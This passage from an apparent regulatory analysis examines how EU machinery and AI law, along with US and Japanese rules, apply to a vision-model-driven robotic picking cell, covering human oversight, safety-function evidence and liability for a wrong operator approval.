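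The Regulation has rules for a human supervisor, who receives alerts from a machine and can stop or restart it. These rules apply to autonomous mobile machinery, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers. The picking cell therefore needs an approving operator only if its risk assessment calls for one.

### Human oversight after the 2026 changes

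Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. These requirements would suit the picking cell's console, but they do not apply to it directly.

To avoid overlapping rules, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI, and Article 14 is not one of them. The amending regulation, whose official text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, machine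 manufacturers will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

Human oversight requirements for machinery will instead come through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to it that reflect Article 14 and the AI Act's other technical requirements for high-risk systems, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the full instruction, which also covers quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until standards for these requirements exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those harmonised under the AI Act.

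The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI. AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. The term "self-evolving" is undefined. If it excludes fixed models, even a comparator that protects people might need no third-party assessment and so fall outside the new oversight requirements.

The instruction also leaves out Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules may therefore require the manufacturer to provide a usable console but not require the factory to put a trained person in front of it. That second duty would have to come from workplace safety law.

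The AI Act's duty to support staff's AI literacy applies to a factory whose AI is not high-risk, but on a literal reading it does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery.

### The United States and Japan

No US federal agency approves industrial robots before sale. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA enforces this duty along with specific rules, such as those on lockout. The US version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary, but OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was recognised. None of these rules requires a person to approve a robot's movements.

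Japan also puts the main duty on the employer. A safety ordinance requires a fence or an equivalent measure wherever contact with an industrial robot could endanger workers. Since 2013, the labour ministry has accepted work without a fence if a risk assessment shows that the danger is gone or if the robot meets ISO 10218, a voluntary international standard.

### The picking cell in two versions

Suppose a manufacturer sells the picking cell in the EU after 20 January 2027. In the production version, the comparator only prevents scrap and downtime, while a separate safety controller protects people. In the safety version, people work next to the arm without a fence, and the manufacturer relies on the comparator to stop the arm from moving unsafely towards them.

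| | Production version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI under TR 5469 | Safety functions without AI protect people from AI-controlled equipment | AI is inside a safety function |
| What the evidence must cover | Gate, scanner, speed limit, stopping distance and fence | The same safeguards where fitted, plus the cameras, both models and the comparator |
| Errors that both models share | A production problem | Dangerous failures of the safety function |
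| Conformity assessment | By the manufacturer | By a notified body if the models count as self-evolving |
| Changing the threshold | The factory may do it | Not allowed if it could create a hazard |
| Retraining a model | Test production again | Test the safety function again |

For the production version, the manufacturer must show that neither the models' commands nor the operator's approval can block the safety controller. The fence must also hold back a casting that the arm drops or throws. The models' accuracy hardly matters for this evidence, because the safeguards must work even if every proposal is wrong.

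The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function by its role in reducing a risk and by what could happen if it fails. If the manufacturer chooses a weaker fence because the comparator should prevent dropped castings, the comparator is a safety function, even if the manual calls it a production feature.

The AI Act's amended definition of a safety component covers the protection of property, but another new clause excludes AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety. A comparator that prevents a casting from wrecking a 20,000-dollar fixture arguably both protects property and controls quality, and the text does not settle which clause prevails.

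The safety version needs far stronger evidence. With the earlier figures, two agreeing models let through about one unsafe movement in 10,000 castings, or one every 80 hours at 1,000 castings per eight-hour shift. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Even if only one in 100 of these movements could injure somebody, the rate would still be 125 times that limit.

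Testing alone could hardly prove that a better pair of models is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That would take 342 years with one cell running day and night, or about four months with 1,000 cells. The result would hold only if nobody changed the models during the test and the test conditions matched normal use.

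This comparison is only a rough guide because there is no agreed way to convert a VLA model's error rate into a performance level. If "self-evolving" is read narrowly, a manufacturer could also end up assessing such a safety function without an independent assessor or an established standard. A cautious manufacturer would get an independent assessment anyway, or add a scanner and a safety controller that do not depend on the models.

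Inspectors may also have trouble checking machines that use neural networks. The Regulation entitles authorities to a machine's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. It defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, which does not cover the millions or billions of numbers in a neural network. Whether those numbers count as "programming logic" is unclear.

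### Who answers for a wrong approval

Under the Machinery Regulation, the company that joins the arm, gripper, models and console into a finished cell is normally the cell's manufacturer. This company is often an integrator, a firm that builds robot systems for factories. The manufacturer takes responsibility for the cell's compliance by signing the EU declaration of conformity. According to the recitals, a factory that builds a cell for its own use has the same obligations.

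EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says the Regulation's requirements are aimed at manufacturers and other "economic operators". These are companies such as importers, not the person at the console. EU workplace law separately makes that person's employer responsible for safety in every aspect of the work. Workers must take reasonable care, but this does not relieve the employer of responsibility.

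The following answers are likely ones for the picking cell, since national laws differ and courts have had little opportunity to consider such cases.

| Why the approval was wrong | Who probably answers first |
|---|---|
| The console showed an old image or hid the casting's edge | The cell's manufacturer, often the integrator |
| The operator had no training or far too many requests | The employer |
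| The factory changed a model or setting against the manufacturer's instructions | The employer |
| The operator knowingly approved a dangerous movement | The employer towards the safety authorities, and possibly the operator under employment or criminal law |

A manufacturer would struggle to defend a design in which one wrong approval can injure somebody, even if the operator was careless. Experiments on automation bias make it hard to argue that such an error was not reasonably foreseeable.

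Retraining can shift responsibility, but the Regulation leaves some cases uncovered. A company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machinery. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures for stability or mechanical strength.

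If a factory retrains model B and the two models then share more errors, the risk clearly increases in the safety version. But if the remedy is to restore the old model, it is doubtful whether the retraining counts as a substantial modification. If the manufacturer planned for retraining from the start, its original risk assessment should cover it. A contract should therefore state who may retrain the models and who must test the cell afterwards.

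New EU product liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. Under them, an injured worker can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective cell without proving negligence. The rules do not cover damage to property used only for work, so the integrator and the factory have to settle the cost of a wrecked fixture through their contract or national law.

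None of these EU rules limits the number of approval requests per hour or sets a minimum time for answering them. After an accident, the parties would have to argue whether the operator had a fair chance to judge the proposal. The console should therefore store the image and paths it displayed, the operator's answer, the time taken and the number of other requests waiting.
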